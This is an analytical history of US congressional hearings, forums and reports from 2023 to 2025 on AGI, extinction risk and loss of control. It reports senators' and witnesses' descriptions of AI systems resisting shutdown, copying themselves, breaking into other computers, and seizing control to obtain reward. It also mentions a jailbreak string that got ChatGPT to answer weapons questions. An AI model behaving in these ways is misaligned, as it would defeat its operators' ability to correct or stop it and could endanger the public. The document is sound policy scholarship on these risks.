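On 22 June, the House Science Committee held a hearing titled "Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest". Its chair, Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, said in his opening statement that perhaps the most important question for Congress was how to support AI development that served the national interest.

Lucas was mainly concerned with China. He cited a Stanford study that found nine of the ten universities publishing the most AI papers were Chinese, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in tenth place. He also pointed to the war in Ukraine, where armies were already using autonomous drones and AI analysis of satellite images. He wanted safeguards "without overregulation", and said that progress did not have to compromise safety.

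Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, listed misinformation, discrimination and threats to cybersecurity among the possible harms. She added that some people had "even posited existential risks to the very nature of our society", then moved on to research, the workforce and copyright. Two of the five witnesses were Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face, a company through which developers share AI models. The others were a venture capitalist, a Harvard fellow in responsible AI and the director of a Georgetown research centre on emerging technology.

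Lofgren's mention of existential risk shows that the idea had reached the leaders of the House Science Committee, though she did not adopt it. Both leaders took credit for the 2020 research law and proposed to build on it. In the Senate, Blumenthal and Hawley were considering whether to license AI companies.

### 25 July: timing, biology and control

Blumenthal opened his subcommittee's July hearing, ten weeks after Altman's, by saying that people in Connecticut and around the country kept calling AI "scary". He said they were gripped by the science-fiction image of an intelligent machine that was out of control, copied itself and perhaps created pandemic viruses, and he told the witnesses that their written testimony had reinforced those fears. He spoke of human extinction and called for research into countermeasures against autonomous systems, such as a device "programmed to resist any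 turning off", according to Hendrix's second *Transcript* (2023). In May he had taken a warning about humanity's survival to be about jobs, but this time he raised the subject himself, although he still described job losses as potentially one of the worst nightmares.

The witnesses were two scientists and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, had helped to invent deep learning. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, had spent most of the previous decade studying how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

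Bengio gave a shorter timescale than the Senate had heard in May, when Marcus suggested 50 years for AGI. Bengio said that he and other leading researchers had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but systems like ChatGPT had surprised them, and they now thought it could arrive "within a few years or decades". He said that getting there in five years would be especially worrying because it would leave too little time to prepare. Russell gave no date. He did not consider language models to be AGI, but he thought they were one piece of the puzzle, and said that many researchers now saw AGI on the horizon.

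Amodei was most specific about biological weapons, which Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts. He said that some steps in making these weapons require knowledge that people cannot find through Google or in textbooks, which helps protect the public. The study had found that existing AI tools could fill in some of those steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued, Amodei saw a substantial risk that in two to three years AI could fill in all of them and allow many more people to carry out large attacks.

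Anthropic had measured what existing tools could do, but it was assessing its own field, and Amodei did not describe the experiments in his oral testimony. The figure of two to three years was a projection that assumed models would keep improving at a similar pace. He said that Anthropic had briefed government officials and that they found the results disquieting. His warning was still much easier to act on than Altman's remark that things could go "quite wrong", because Amodei named a weapon, a mechanism and a timeframe.

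Amodei was more tentative about loss of control. He thought truly autonomous models were further off than the biological danger, though perhaps not by much. Blumenthal asked him about AutoGPT, a program that lets a chatbot take actions on the internet. Amodei replied that such programs did not yet work very well and posed little danger, but they showed where the technology was heading.

Russell explained how people might lose control of AI even if nobody meant any harm. Like Brockman in 2018, he warned of machines with badly specified goals. He called this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. His example was social media, where companies trained algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms did so by manipulating users and polarising societies. With language models, he said, "we don't even know what their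 objectives are", because they learn to imitate people and probably absorb human goals along the way. He reminded the committee that Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, had warned in 1951 to expect machines to take control once they outstripped human powers.

Bengio warned of both misuse and loss of control. He estimated that good regulation might reduce the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of a hundred. He called this a calculation but did not show how he made it, so the number is best taken as a sign of how much he thought regulation could achieve. Because some people would ignore any rules, he also wanted secure laboratories to develop defences. He wanted these laboratories spread across several allied countries, in case one country's government ceased to be democratic.

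### What the senators asked in July

Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election. In the second round he returned to extreme risk, this time asking about loss of control rather than misuse. He said "superhuman AI" made him think of a system that could develop a pandemic virus on its own, decide on its own that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or contaminate Washington's water supply. He asked whether countermeasures were within human reach.

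Blumenthal also said he believed the witnesses all agreed that superhuman AI was not decades away but "perhaps just a couple of years away". They had not said that. He seems to have combined two forecasts into one more alarming than either. Amodei's two to three years applied to biological weapons, and Bengio's range for human-level AI extended to decades. Bengio answered that it could take a few years "but it could also be a couple of decades", because nobody can predict research.

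Russell had proposed requiring operators to use a kill switch if a system broke into other computers or copied itself, and requiring the government to recall any system that broke certain limits. Blumenthal asked Amodei whether the law should require something similar, and Amodei said yes. He said tests would ideally catch every danger before release, but the science of testing was too young for that, and a system that had passed would probably turn out to be unsafe at least once. All three witnesses supported a requirement to report serious failures, as airlines must.

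Blumenthal also asked about companies that let anyone download their models, as Meta, the owner of Facebook, had done with LLaMA. He and Hawley had already written to Meta about it. Amodei thought the models released so far were fairly low in risk, but said that a company can change a model it runs itself or cut off a user who abuses it, and can do neither once people have their own copies. Bengio made a similar argument about people who wanted to build weapons but lacked the expertise. Russell compared releasing models this way to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets.

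Hawley showed much less interest in any of this. His priorities for legislation were "workers, kids, consumers, and national security". When he talked about control of AI, he meant ownership, and his idea of a dystopia was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled the technology and became governments in themselves. He questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had put at $300 million and at least 10 percent. He also asked what would happen to the supply of AI chips if China invaded Taiwan, and raised the case of workers in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual text for OpenAI, some for an average of $1.46 an hour.

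At the end, he asked each witness for one or two things that Congress should do right away. Russell wanted an agency and the recall rule. Bengio wanted as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. Amodei repeated his call for compulsory testing and said he didn't mind which agency ran it, so long as it started quickly. He suggested aiming for 2025 or 2026, but said there was some chance that 2024 would be necessary. He warned that without such restraints "we're gonna have a really bad time".

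Klobuchar and Blackburn, the only other senators to speak, asked mainly about election fakes, scams, privacy and musicians' income. Blumenthal noted that many senators were travelling back to Washington that day, which may explain the low attendance. Still, the May and July hearings differed mainly in Blumenthal's own concerns and the choice of witnesses. His focus had moved from job losses to human extinction after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's public warnings and the open letters published that spring. Hawley's concerns had changed little.

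### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The two senators nevertheless agreed on what to do. They had already introduced a short bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, and in early September they published a broader plan. Inside Privacy (2023) dates the announcement to 8 September, but the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), is dated 7 September. Blumenthal called the plan "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections".

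The framework was a set of principles for a future law. Companies that developed sophisticated models, or models for use in high-risk situations, would have to register with an independent oversight body, which would run the licensing system. The first category resembled Altman's proposal to license the most capable models, and the second partly resembled Montgomery's emphasis on risky uses.

The framework's other main element was liability. The oversight body could take action against companies, and people harmed by AI could sue them directly. Hawley had asked for the right to sue in May as an alternative to an agency. By July, Blumenthal was defending private lawsuits as a check on an agency that might fall under the industry's influence, so the framework included both an oversight body and private lawsuits. It also called for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced AI away from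 adversary nations, along with transparency and protection for consumers and children.

None of the main headings in the Benton Institute's *Sens. Blumenthal & Hawley Announce Bipartisan Framework on Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) mentions extinction or loss of control. A licensing body could have tested for both risks, and Amodei had argued in July that a testing system built for one danger could later cover others. But a senator could support the framework without believing in either risk, so it suited a partnership between Blumenthal, who had begun to talk about machines that resist being turned off, and Hawley, who mainly distrusted the companies.

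The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2023) announced a 12 September hearing on the plan. The witnesses would be Microsoft's president, Brad Smith; the chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year. The hearing took place the day before the Senate's first AI forum (Crowell & Moring, *Oversight of AI*, 2023). The forum was much larger, and the two senators did not control it.

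## September 2023 to December 2024: closed forums, a roadmap and a narrower agenda

On 13 September 2023, the day after Blumenthal and Hawley's hearing on their framework, more than 65 senators met in private to hear Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and 19 other guests talk about AI. The meeting was the first of nine "AI Insight Forums" that Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the Senate majority, held that autumn with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

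Schumer thought the usual committee hearings were too slow for AI. When he announced his plans in June, he cited experts who predicted that the world could be "wholly unrecognizable" in a few years, according to Miller's (2023) running record of the forums, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, also chose forums because AI did not fit within any one committee's field and because they wanted experts who rarely met to challenge each other in front of senators.

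After the general discussion in September, the other eight forums covered innovation, jobs, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risks, and national security. Only the forum on long-term risks was mainly about catastrophe. More than 150 experts took part in the nine forums.

### Why the doors were closed

The hosts expected guests to speak more candidly without cameras. Schumer told reporters after the first forum that the participants had talked to each other "unvarnished". Mike Capps, who runs the software company Howso, attended the seventh forum and thought the format worked. According to *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023), he said the senators asked well-informed questions and nobody was trying to score a partisan point for television. He saw about 80 congressional staff taking notes.

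The format also kept the public from hearing what powerful companies were asking for. Reporters could not attend, and senators in the audience at the first forum could not ask questions. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, criticised the decision to hold it in private, and Hawley refused to go. About 60 percent of the guests at the first forum were public figures from well-known technology companies. Later guest lists were more varied, and five of the 15 people at the forum on jobs came from trade unions.

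Outsiders know more about these meetings than about most closed briefings because many of the guests' written statements are public. The statements show what each guest wanted senators to know. The main evidence about the discussions themselves is what participants told reporters afterwards and the short summaries the hosts published the following May.

At the first forum, Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. He presented this as a consensus, but the guests had agreed on little, since a licensing agency and a rule about labelling fake videos would both count as a role. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who attended the second forum, told Miller that the rest was "a question of degree".

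### The forum on "doomsday scenarios"

The eighth forum, on 6 December 2023, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The seventeen guests had an hour to discuss the risks and an hour to discuss possible solutions. Apart from the hosts, the only senators who attended any of it were Democrats Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California.

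In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer said the goal was "not to cause panic" but to consider what guardrails, if any, could prevent long-term harm. He asked whether AI might help someone create a deadly pathogen or surpass the smartest humans. He treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, a system so powerful that people would see it as a "digital god". He also asked his guests to avoid the usual comparisons with fire, electricity and nuclear power, though several of their written statements relied on them.

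Schumer then gave each guest 30 seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)". P(doom) is researchers' slang for the probability that AGI will be disastrous for humanity. According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), one participant found it "kind of surreal" to hear this in the Senate and said the answers varied widely. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, gave a double-digit figure. Several people said zero. Schumer declined to give his own.

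Stuart Russell, who had testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in July, told Miller that the people who said zero were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. He also objected to the question, because he thought the outcome depended on what people decided to do and should not be forecast like the weather.

#### The case for worry

The most worried guests began by noting that engineers do not understand how their systems work. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) compared modern AI development to growing something rather than building it. Developers design a learning procedure, the procedure adjusts trillions of numbers, and nobody can read the system's goals from the result. He concluded that human extinction was the most likely outcome if developers built smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, though he did not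 think existing systems posed that threat.

Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, explained in more detail how a system might come to have harmful goals. Someone might deliberately instruct it to put its own survival first. Safety rules might also fail, and he noted that researchers had already found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer any question, including requests for help with weapons. Finally, because developers train a model by rewarding behaviour they like, a sufficiently capable system might come to want the reward for its own sake and take control from its operators to give itself that reward.

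He also described how people could lose control without any AI going rogue. Organisations might hand over more and more decisions to AI because it was cheaper and faster and their competitors were doing the same, until people no longer had much say. He wrote that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that nobody has reproduced in a laboratory. But based on the academic work he knew of, he thought catastrophe was "a distinct possibility, not a remote one".

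Bengio and Russell both wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe, as drug companies must before selling a medicine. Bengio wanted the proof before a company finished training a dangerous model, and he wanted regulators to have an off-switch. Russell, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), conceded that "safe" was too vague for a legal test. He suggested starting with a few things a system must never do, such as copy itself, break into other computers or reveal classified information.

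But if nobody understands these systems, no company could supply such a proof, so a strict version of the rule would stop development of the most powerful models until the science improved. Russell saw this pressure as an advantage, because it would make companies do the research. Bourgon explicitly called for a halt, proposing that the United States lead a coalition of countries that would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. The coalition would enforce the agreement by controlling advanced chips.

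#### The case against it

In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), the AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng wrote that he could see no plausible path from AI to human extinction. He said most arguments for the risk amounted to "it could happen", which nobody can disprove. He asked for estimates that broke a catastrophe down into steps, and gave an example covering the next 100 years.

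First, a leading AI system would have to adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, which he put at less than one chance in 1,000. Other AI systems would then have to fail to notice or stop it (less than one in 100). Finally, the rogue system would have to gain the means to kill everyone (also less than one in 100). Multiplying the three gives one chance in 10 million.

Ng's method is useful because it lets people see which step they disagree about. His result is much less useful, because he gave little evidence for the three numbers and small changes to them matter a great deal. He partly acknowledged this when he called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. If each step had a 10 percent chance, the total would be one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times his result. The steps may also be linked. If companies train their systems in similar ways, whatever makes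 one system go wrong could also affect the others that were supposed to stop it.

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, argued that even a one-in-a-thousand risk of this kind deserves attention. Someone can accept his argument without believing that catastrophe is likely, but would have to reject estimates as low as Ng's.

Ng also thought Congress should regulate uses of AI instead of the underlying models, much as IBM had argued in May. He wrote that regulating large models made no more sense than regulating powerful motors, because the same motor can drive a blender or a weapon. The comparison works well for misuse but less well for loss of control, because motors do not form plans and Bengio was concerned about systems that do.

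The investor Martin Casado, in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), listed "AI doomerism" among the greatest technological risks. He worried that speculative fears would lead to rules that only large companies could afford to follow, and that China would then overtake the United States. He particularly defended open-source AI, which anyone can download, inspect and change. He also claimed, without citing research, that recent advances had "solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions. Russell, in his statement for the same meeting, described the models' inner workings as largely impossible to understand.

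Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had already defended open models in testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023. He argued that openness helps more people find flaws and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. Eight weeks earlier, Russell had argued the opposite before Blumenthal's subcommittee.

LeCun's dissent carried weight because he, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. A senator could not easily settle the matter by deferring to the most eminent scientist. Bengio wrote that all three expected AGI within a few years to a few decades, but they disagreed about whether engineers could control such a system, which LeCun was confident they could.

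Other guests cared more about how much attention AGI should get than about whether it was possible. Okezue Bell, president of the advocacy group Fidutam, told Miller that many participants wanted to tackle nearer-term harms, such as discrimination and disinformation, partly because these could grow into larger ones. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, grouped AGI with other unproven dangers, such as a particle accelerator creating a black hole.

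Each side also suspected the other's motives. Russell pointed to the financial interests of people who denied the risk, while Ng wrote that large companies exaggerated it to keep out competitors and that non-profits did so to raise money. Both could be partly right, but neither claim is evidence about whether an advanced AI system would resist being switched off.

*Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) lists four points on which Schumer thought everyone could agree. One was that alignment research was "key to decreasing existential risk" and that the federal government should help it happen quickly. But he told reporters that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected. That afternoon he hosted the forum on national security, where 21 guests, mostly from the technology and defence industries, discussed competition with China and the need for more military spending. Miller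 counted eight references to China in Schumer's opening remarks of about 450 words.

### What survived into the roadmap

The four hosts published their conclusions in May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually known as the Senate roadmap. It listed suggestions for committees and contained no legislation. Rounds had told Axios the previous December that the group had "five or six" bills in mind but would not name them, because committees would be less willing to work on bills that already had an owner.

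The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's most concrete proposal in the roadmap was that the government should spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence as soon as possible. The figure came from the national security commission that Eric Schmidt had chaired. The senators also supported funding for the AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department that would test advanced models.

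The roadmap discussed AGI in its chapter on national security. The senators noted that nobody agreed on what AGI was or how to tell when someone had built it. They encouraged the relevant committees to define it with experts' help, work out how likely and how dangerous it would be, and develop "an appropriate policy framework based on that analysis". They also wanted the intelligence agencies to keep watching for AGI development by foreign adversaries.

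Four senior senators from both parties had asked Congress in writing to assess the risk of AGI, a subject that a subcommittee chair had called farfetched six years earlier. The senators did not say which committees were relevant, set a deadline or suggest what a policy might contain.

On risk more generally, they encouraged companies to test their systems and to hold back any that could not meet industry standards. They asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before release, and to base any future rules on what a system can do. Comparing the roadmap with the proposals from the eighth forum shows how much the senators softened or left out:

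| Proposal at the eighth forum | The roadmap's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|
| Government permission to develop the most powerful models (Bourgon, Bengio) | Committees should decide when testing before release ought to be compulsory |
| Developers must prove safety before release (Russell, Bengio) | Companies should test voluntarily and follow industry standards |
| An off-switch that a regulator can use (Bengio) | None |
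| A register of advanced AI chips (Bourgon) | Committees should study whether security features on chips are feasible |
| More money for agencies to measure risks (Ng) | Funding for federal testing and the AI Safety Institute |

The senators kept only Ng's proposal largely intact, and it was the only one that placed no new duty on companies. They did not recommend alignment research by name, although Schumer had called it key five months earlier. They also gave the eighth forum a milder title, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

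The roadmap was much more specific about misuse. It called for federal agencies to assess how AI could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also asked committees to consider when a model might be so dangerous in an enemy's hands that the government should classify it, as it does some information about nuclear weapons. This would have been a drastic power over private companies, but it was meant to keep powerful systems from adversaries and would not have helped developers control them.

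The AI Now Institute and other groups critical of the industry answered the roadmap with a "shadow report", which faulted the senators for favouring the industry's priorities over enforceable rules. Technology trade groups welcomed the research money and the emphasis on innovation. The roadmap's critics included people worried about bias and jobs as well as people worried about extinction, since both groups had hoped for binding rules.

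A month later, Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* reported that the roadmap had "largely sidestepped" existential risk and mentioned it only once, in a summary of the eighth forum. The roadmap's introduction also refers to "potential doomsday scenarios". According to Roll Call, one reason was that part of the industry thought the fears were overblown. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, told one of Schumer's meetings that AI was not an existential risk and did not need a licensing regime. IBM preferred that courts hold companies liable for the harm they caused.

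### Romney's group and the former insiders

A few members kept working on extreme risk outside Schumer's process. In April 2024, a month before the roadmap, Senators Mitt Romney (Republican, Utah), Jack Reed (Democrat, Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas) and Angus King (independent, Maine) proposed a framework for AI regulation. They wanted a federal agency or coordinating body to enforce safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats from AI. The safeguards would apply only to "the very largest and most advanced models."

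The framework was much narrower than Blumenthal and Hawley's, which also covered consumers, children and high-risk uses. Its focus on four kinds of weapon or attack made it easier to defend against the charge that it was science fiction, and the government already had experts who could judge the danger from three of them. The framework did not address loss of control, and a regulator that tested a model for knowledge of pathogens would not necessarily notice that the model could copy itself.

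Romney told Roll Call that legislation was unlikely that year because Congress moved "as slow as molasses", particularly before an election. His group did not introduce a bill until 19 December 2024, two weeks before he left the Senate, with Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, as an additional sponsor. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for the same four threats. Although it was one of the strongest safety bills of the period, its sponsors called it the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January.

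In the House, Ted Lieu had signed the May 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He and Sara Jacobs, another California Democrat, added a provision to the House's draft of the annual defence bill requiring a human to take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. This dealt with one clear way a machine could cause mass death. Lieu told Roll Call that he and his colleagues were still gathering information on harder problems, such as chatbots that explain how to make a better biological weapon.

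Loss of control was discussed again at a public hearing on 17 September 2024, when Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from people who had worked in the industry. The witnesses were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, a decision the company reversed within days.

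Toner said that insiders and the public differed most in how they thought about AGI. Outsiders tended to see it as science fiction or marketing, she said, but the leading companies were seriously trying to build it. She told the senators that success could at worst lead to human extinction. Saunders thought a company could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years. Gary Marcus had given the same subcommittee an estimate of 50 years in May 2023.

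Saunders's figure was the early end of one person's range, and working at a laboratory does not make someone a reliable forecaster. His testimony about OpenAI's security was closer to direct evidence. He said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. OpenAI would therefore also have had trouble protecting those models from a foreign government.

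The former OpenAI employees who testified also objected to how little outsiders could learn. Companies chose which tests to run and which results to publish, and employees who saw a danger had few protected ways to report it. The witnesses asked for independent checks and legal protection for whistleblowers. Senators could agree that Congress should know what the companies knew even if they disagreed about whether AGI was three or fifty years away, which gave these proposals an advantage over most of those at the eighth forum.

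### The House task force

The House published its own report on 17 December 2024. A task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats had spent most of the year on it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, was the chair, and Lieu was the co-chair. They made 89 recommendations in 15 subject chapters. There were chapters on agriculture, small business, energy use and the preemption of state law, but none on AGI or loss of control. The members recommended that Congress regulate step by step as it learned more and rely on existing agencies where it could.

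Lieu had signed a warning about extinction, and Obernolte understood the technology better than almost anyone in Congress, but they needed a text that the 22 other members could also accept. The bipartisan report is therefore good evidence of what a representative group of House members would support at the end of 2024, but not of what its most worried member believed.

Congress retreated on remedies during this period. In September 2023 two senators proposed a licensing body, but 15 months later neither chamber's main report recommended one. The two reports' priorities were closer to those of the hearings before ChatGPT, with research money, skilled workers and competition with China near the top. The industry group Chamber of Progress found that hearings had already begun to move towards specific harms during 2023.

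The Senate's agenda also consolidated somewhat, mostly around misuse. By the end of 2024, senators of both parties had specified in writing which AI-enabled weapons worried them and which department should look for them. Loss of control was getting more attention, and a few members were committed to the issue, but the Senate's plans still covered it in a single paragraph, in which senators asked someone else to define the problem.

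## 2025: competition with China and the return of superintelligence

In its annual report of November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body whose twelve members are chosen by party leaders in Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. (The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War.) A month later, the House task force published a report with no chapter on AGI. Under the commission's proposal, the government would offer long contracts to leading AI, cloud-computing and data-centre companies. The Defense Department would give their equipment its highest priority rating, so that suppliers had to fill those orders first.

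The commission described AGI as a system that would be at least as good as people in every field of thought and would beat the sharpest human minds at every task. Most researchers would call that superintelligence. The recommendation covered money and supplies but not how to keep such a system under control. Six months earlier, the Senate's AI working group had asked committees to assess how likely and how dangerous AGI was before settling on a policy.

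Congress does not have to follow the commission's advice, and it did not create the programme in 2025. But the recommendation presented AGI as something the United States should want, while most earlier mentions in Congress had treated it as a distant curiosity or a danger. In 2025 members spoke about it in both ways, sometimes within the same five minutes.

### Altman returns to the Senate

Sam Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, almost two years after Blumenthal had asked him about his worst nightmare. The Senate Commerce Committee called the hearing "Winning the AI Race". The other witnesses were Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and Brad Smith of Microsoft.

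Ted Cruz, who had asked in 2016 when Skynet would go online, now chaired the full committee. He said the country could either keep its tradition of entrepreneurial freedom or adopt the "command and control policies of Europe". His model was Congress's approach to the early internet, which it regulated lightly while stopping the states from taxing internet access. Cruz remembered that ban as lasting ten years, though the 1998 law originally ran for three.

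In May 2023 Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits. In 2025 Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI like Europe's. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to the transcript in Cristiano Lima-Strong's *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (2025).

Cruz's wording made it hard for Altman to answer differently, and Altman had never wanted licences for every model. In 2023 he had told Hirono that he meant them for systems approaching AGI, and had also warned that rules might let China move ahead. But he did not tell Cruz that he still favoured a licence for the most powerful systems, although those systems were two years closer.

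Maria Cantwell, now the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set AI standards. Three of the four witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He wanted the industry to first work out the right standards, which a government body could then adopt. He was more consistent about outside testing. When John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked about voluntary evaluations by independent experts, Altman called outside testers a critical part of OpenAI's process.

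Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no. He said that "some policy is good", but that he had become "more afraid that it could go too far" as he learned how the world works. He asked for a single, light federal framework to replace differing state laws. He spent much more time on where he wanted the government's help, especially with electricity, data centres, chip factories and visas for skilled researchers.

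The politics had also changed. In 2023 Lindsey Graham had been enthusiastic about an agency that could revoke licences. In 2025 Schatz, who wanted guardrails, assured Cruz that nobody, even on the Democratic side, was proposing European-style approval before release. Smith, who had testified at Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 hearing on their licensing plan, warned against requiring such approval.

In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Altman was representing his business and adapting to a different mood. That is plausible, since Altman's requests in both years were close to what the senators in charge already wanted to hear. This similarity does not show which set of views, if either, was sincere.

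Senators asked almost nothing about loss of control. Twenty-two of them spoke, mostly about energy, exports, jobs and China. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, said the witnesses' testimony helped him sleep better, as he had been "worried about Terminator and Skynet coming after us". He then asked each witness for five words on how to win the race. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, said in passing that technology should not "take over the human", then asked about OpenAI's corporate structure.

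John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, came closest when he asked, "what about the singularity?" The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so quickly that people can no longer predict or follow what happens. Altman said that AI tools would start to help create their own successors, which some people called the singularity or the takeoff. He expected a new era of human history and recommended "humility and some caution". Fetterman compared the witnesses to Thomas Edison and ended his questioning without asking whether people could control such systems.

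### Beall's two races

Seven weeks later, on 25 June, a House committee asked far more about superintelligence at a hearing subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The House had set up the committee in 2023 to study competition with China, and the hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), opens with that subject. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the hearing, called AI the space race of the 21st century and said the country was in "a new Cold War".

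Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had helped to launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, complicated this more than any other witness. He told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first was for commercial dominance, in which both countries used AI to gain an economic, military and diplomatic edge. He called it an ancient game played with new pieces. The second, which he described as "humanity against time", was the race towards artificial superintelligence.

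Beall wanted to win the first race outright. He recommended tighter controls on chips, faster military adoption, deregulation and the spread of American technology abroad. He cited an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips into China in the previous year.

In the second race, he said, people might lose control of very advanced systems. A superintelligence in the wrong hands or without guardrails could destroy electric grids, develop incurable viruses or empty every bank account in the world. He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponization. If uncontrollable systems appeared imminent, he also wanted a narrow dialogue with China about reducing the risk, provided each side could verify what the other was doing.

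Someone who accepts this distinction can be a hawk on trade and chips and still support limits on superintelligence. But the distinction is harder to apply to a company, because the same laboratories, chips and researchers serve both races, and a more capable model is usually more profitable. Beall's argument therefore depends on being able to tell when ordinary progress has become dangerous, which is presumably why he emphasized testing so much.

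Beall suggested where that line might be when Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about it. Moran said that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, "in ways sometimes that we can't control", and asked "where is the red line where we cannot allow the Chinese" to cross. Beall answered that the danger would start once an AGI-level system could "build itself and build its successors". That answer would apply just as well to a laboratory in San Francisco as to one in China. Moran agreed and repeated that the United States had to win.

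### Clark and Mahnken on speed and safety

Jack Clark had testified for OpenAI in 2019 and now represented Anthropic, which he had co-founded. He told the committee that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient, because "we have to get safety right". He expected powerful AI, which he compared to "a country of geniuses in a data center", to be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. This was much sooner than most forecasts Congress had heard, and Anthropic had an interest in appearing close to success.

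Clark distinguished misuse from what he called accidents, in which systems do things their makers never intended. He said Anthropic had found that careful testing and controls could reduce the risk of its models helping people build biological weapons. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, he said, had the same dangerous abilities without the safeguards. He recommended stronger export controls on chips, more federal capacity to test models, and faster use of AI in government.

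Thomas Mahnken, head of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, was the most worried about going too slowly. He said the United States could fail if it took "counsel of our fears" and let China overtake it, or if it carelessly allowed China to keep stealing its technology. He thought officials in Beijing were probably not having a similar discussion about all the risks.

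He also feared that China's leaders would wrongly trust AI's answers and start a war they could not win, a danger that had little to do with superintelligence. He said Chinese commanders tend to treat war as a science with correct answers, and might trust AI to supply them. He was less afraid that the AI would be right.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked the witnesses whether safety and speed were in conflict. Clark said the industry had not seen a trade-off so far. He compared safety to seat belts and airbags, which had helped sell more cars. "I want to believe you are right," Johnson replied. He then put the question to Mahnken, who said too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down.

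Both answers can be true at different stages. A chatbot that gives reliable answers is easier to sell, so a company has a reason to fix ordinary faults. Clark's seat belt comparison does not cover the case where a test shows that a new model might escape its operators. The safe response would then be to delay or cancel the model, and a competitor that carried on would gain.

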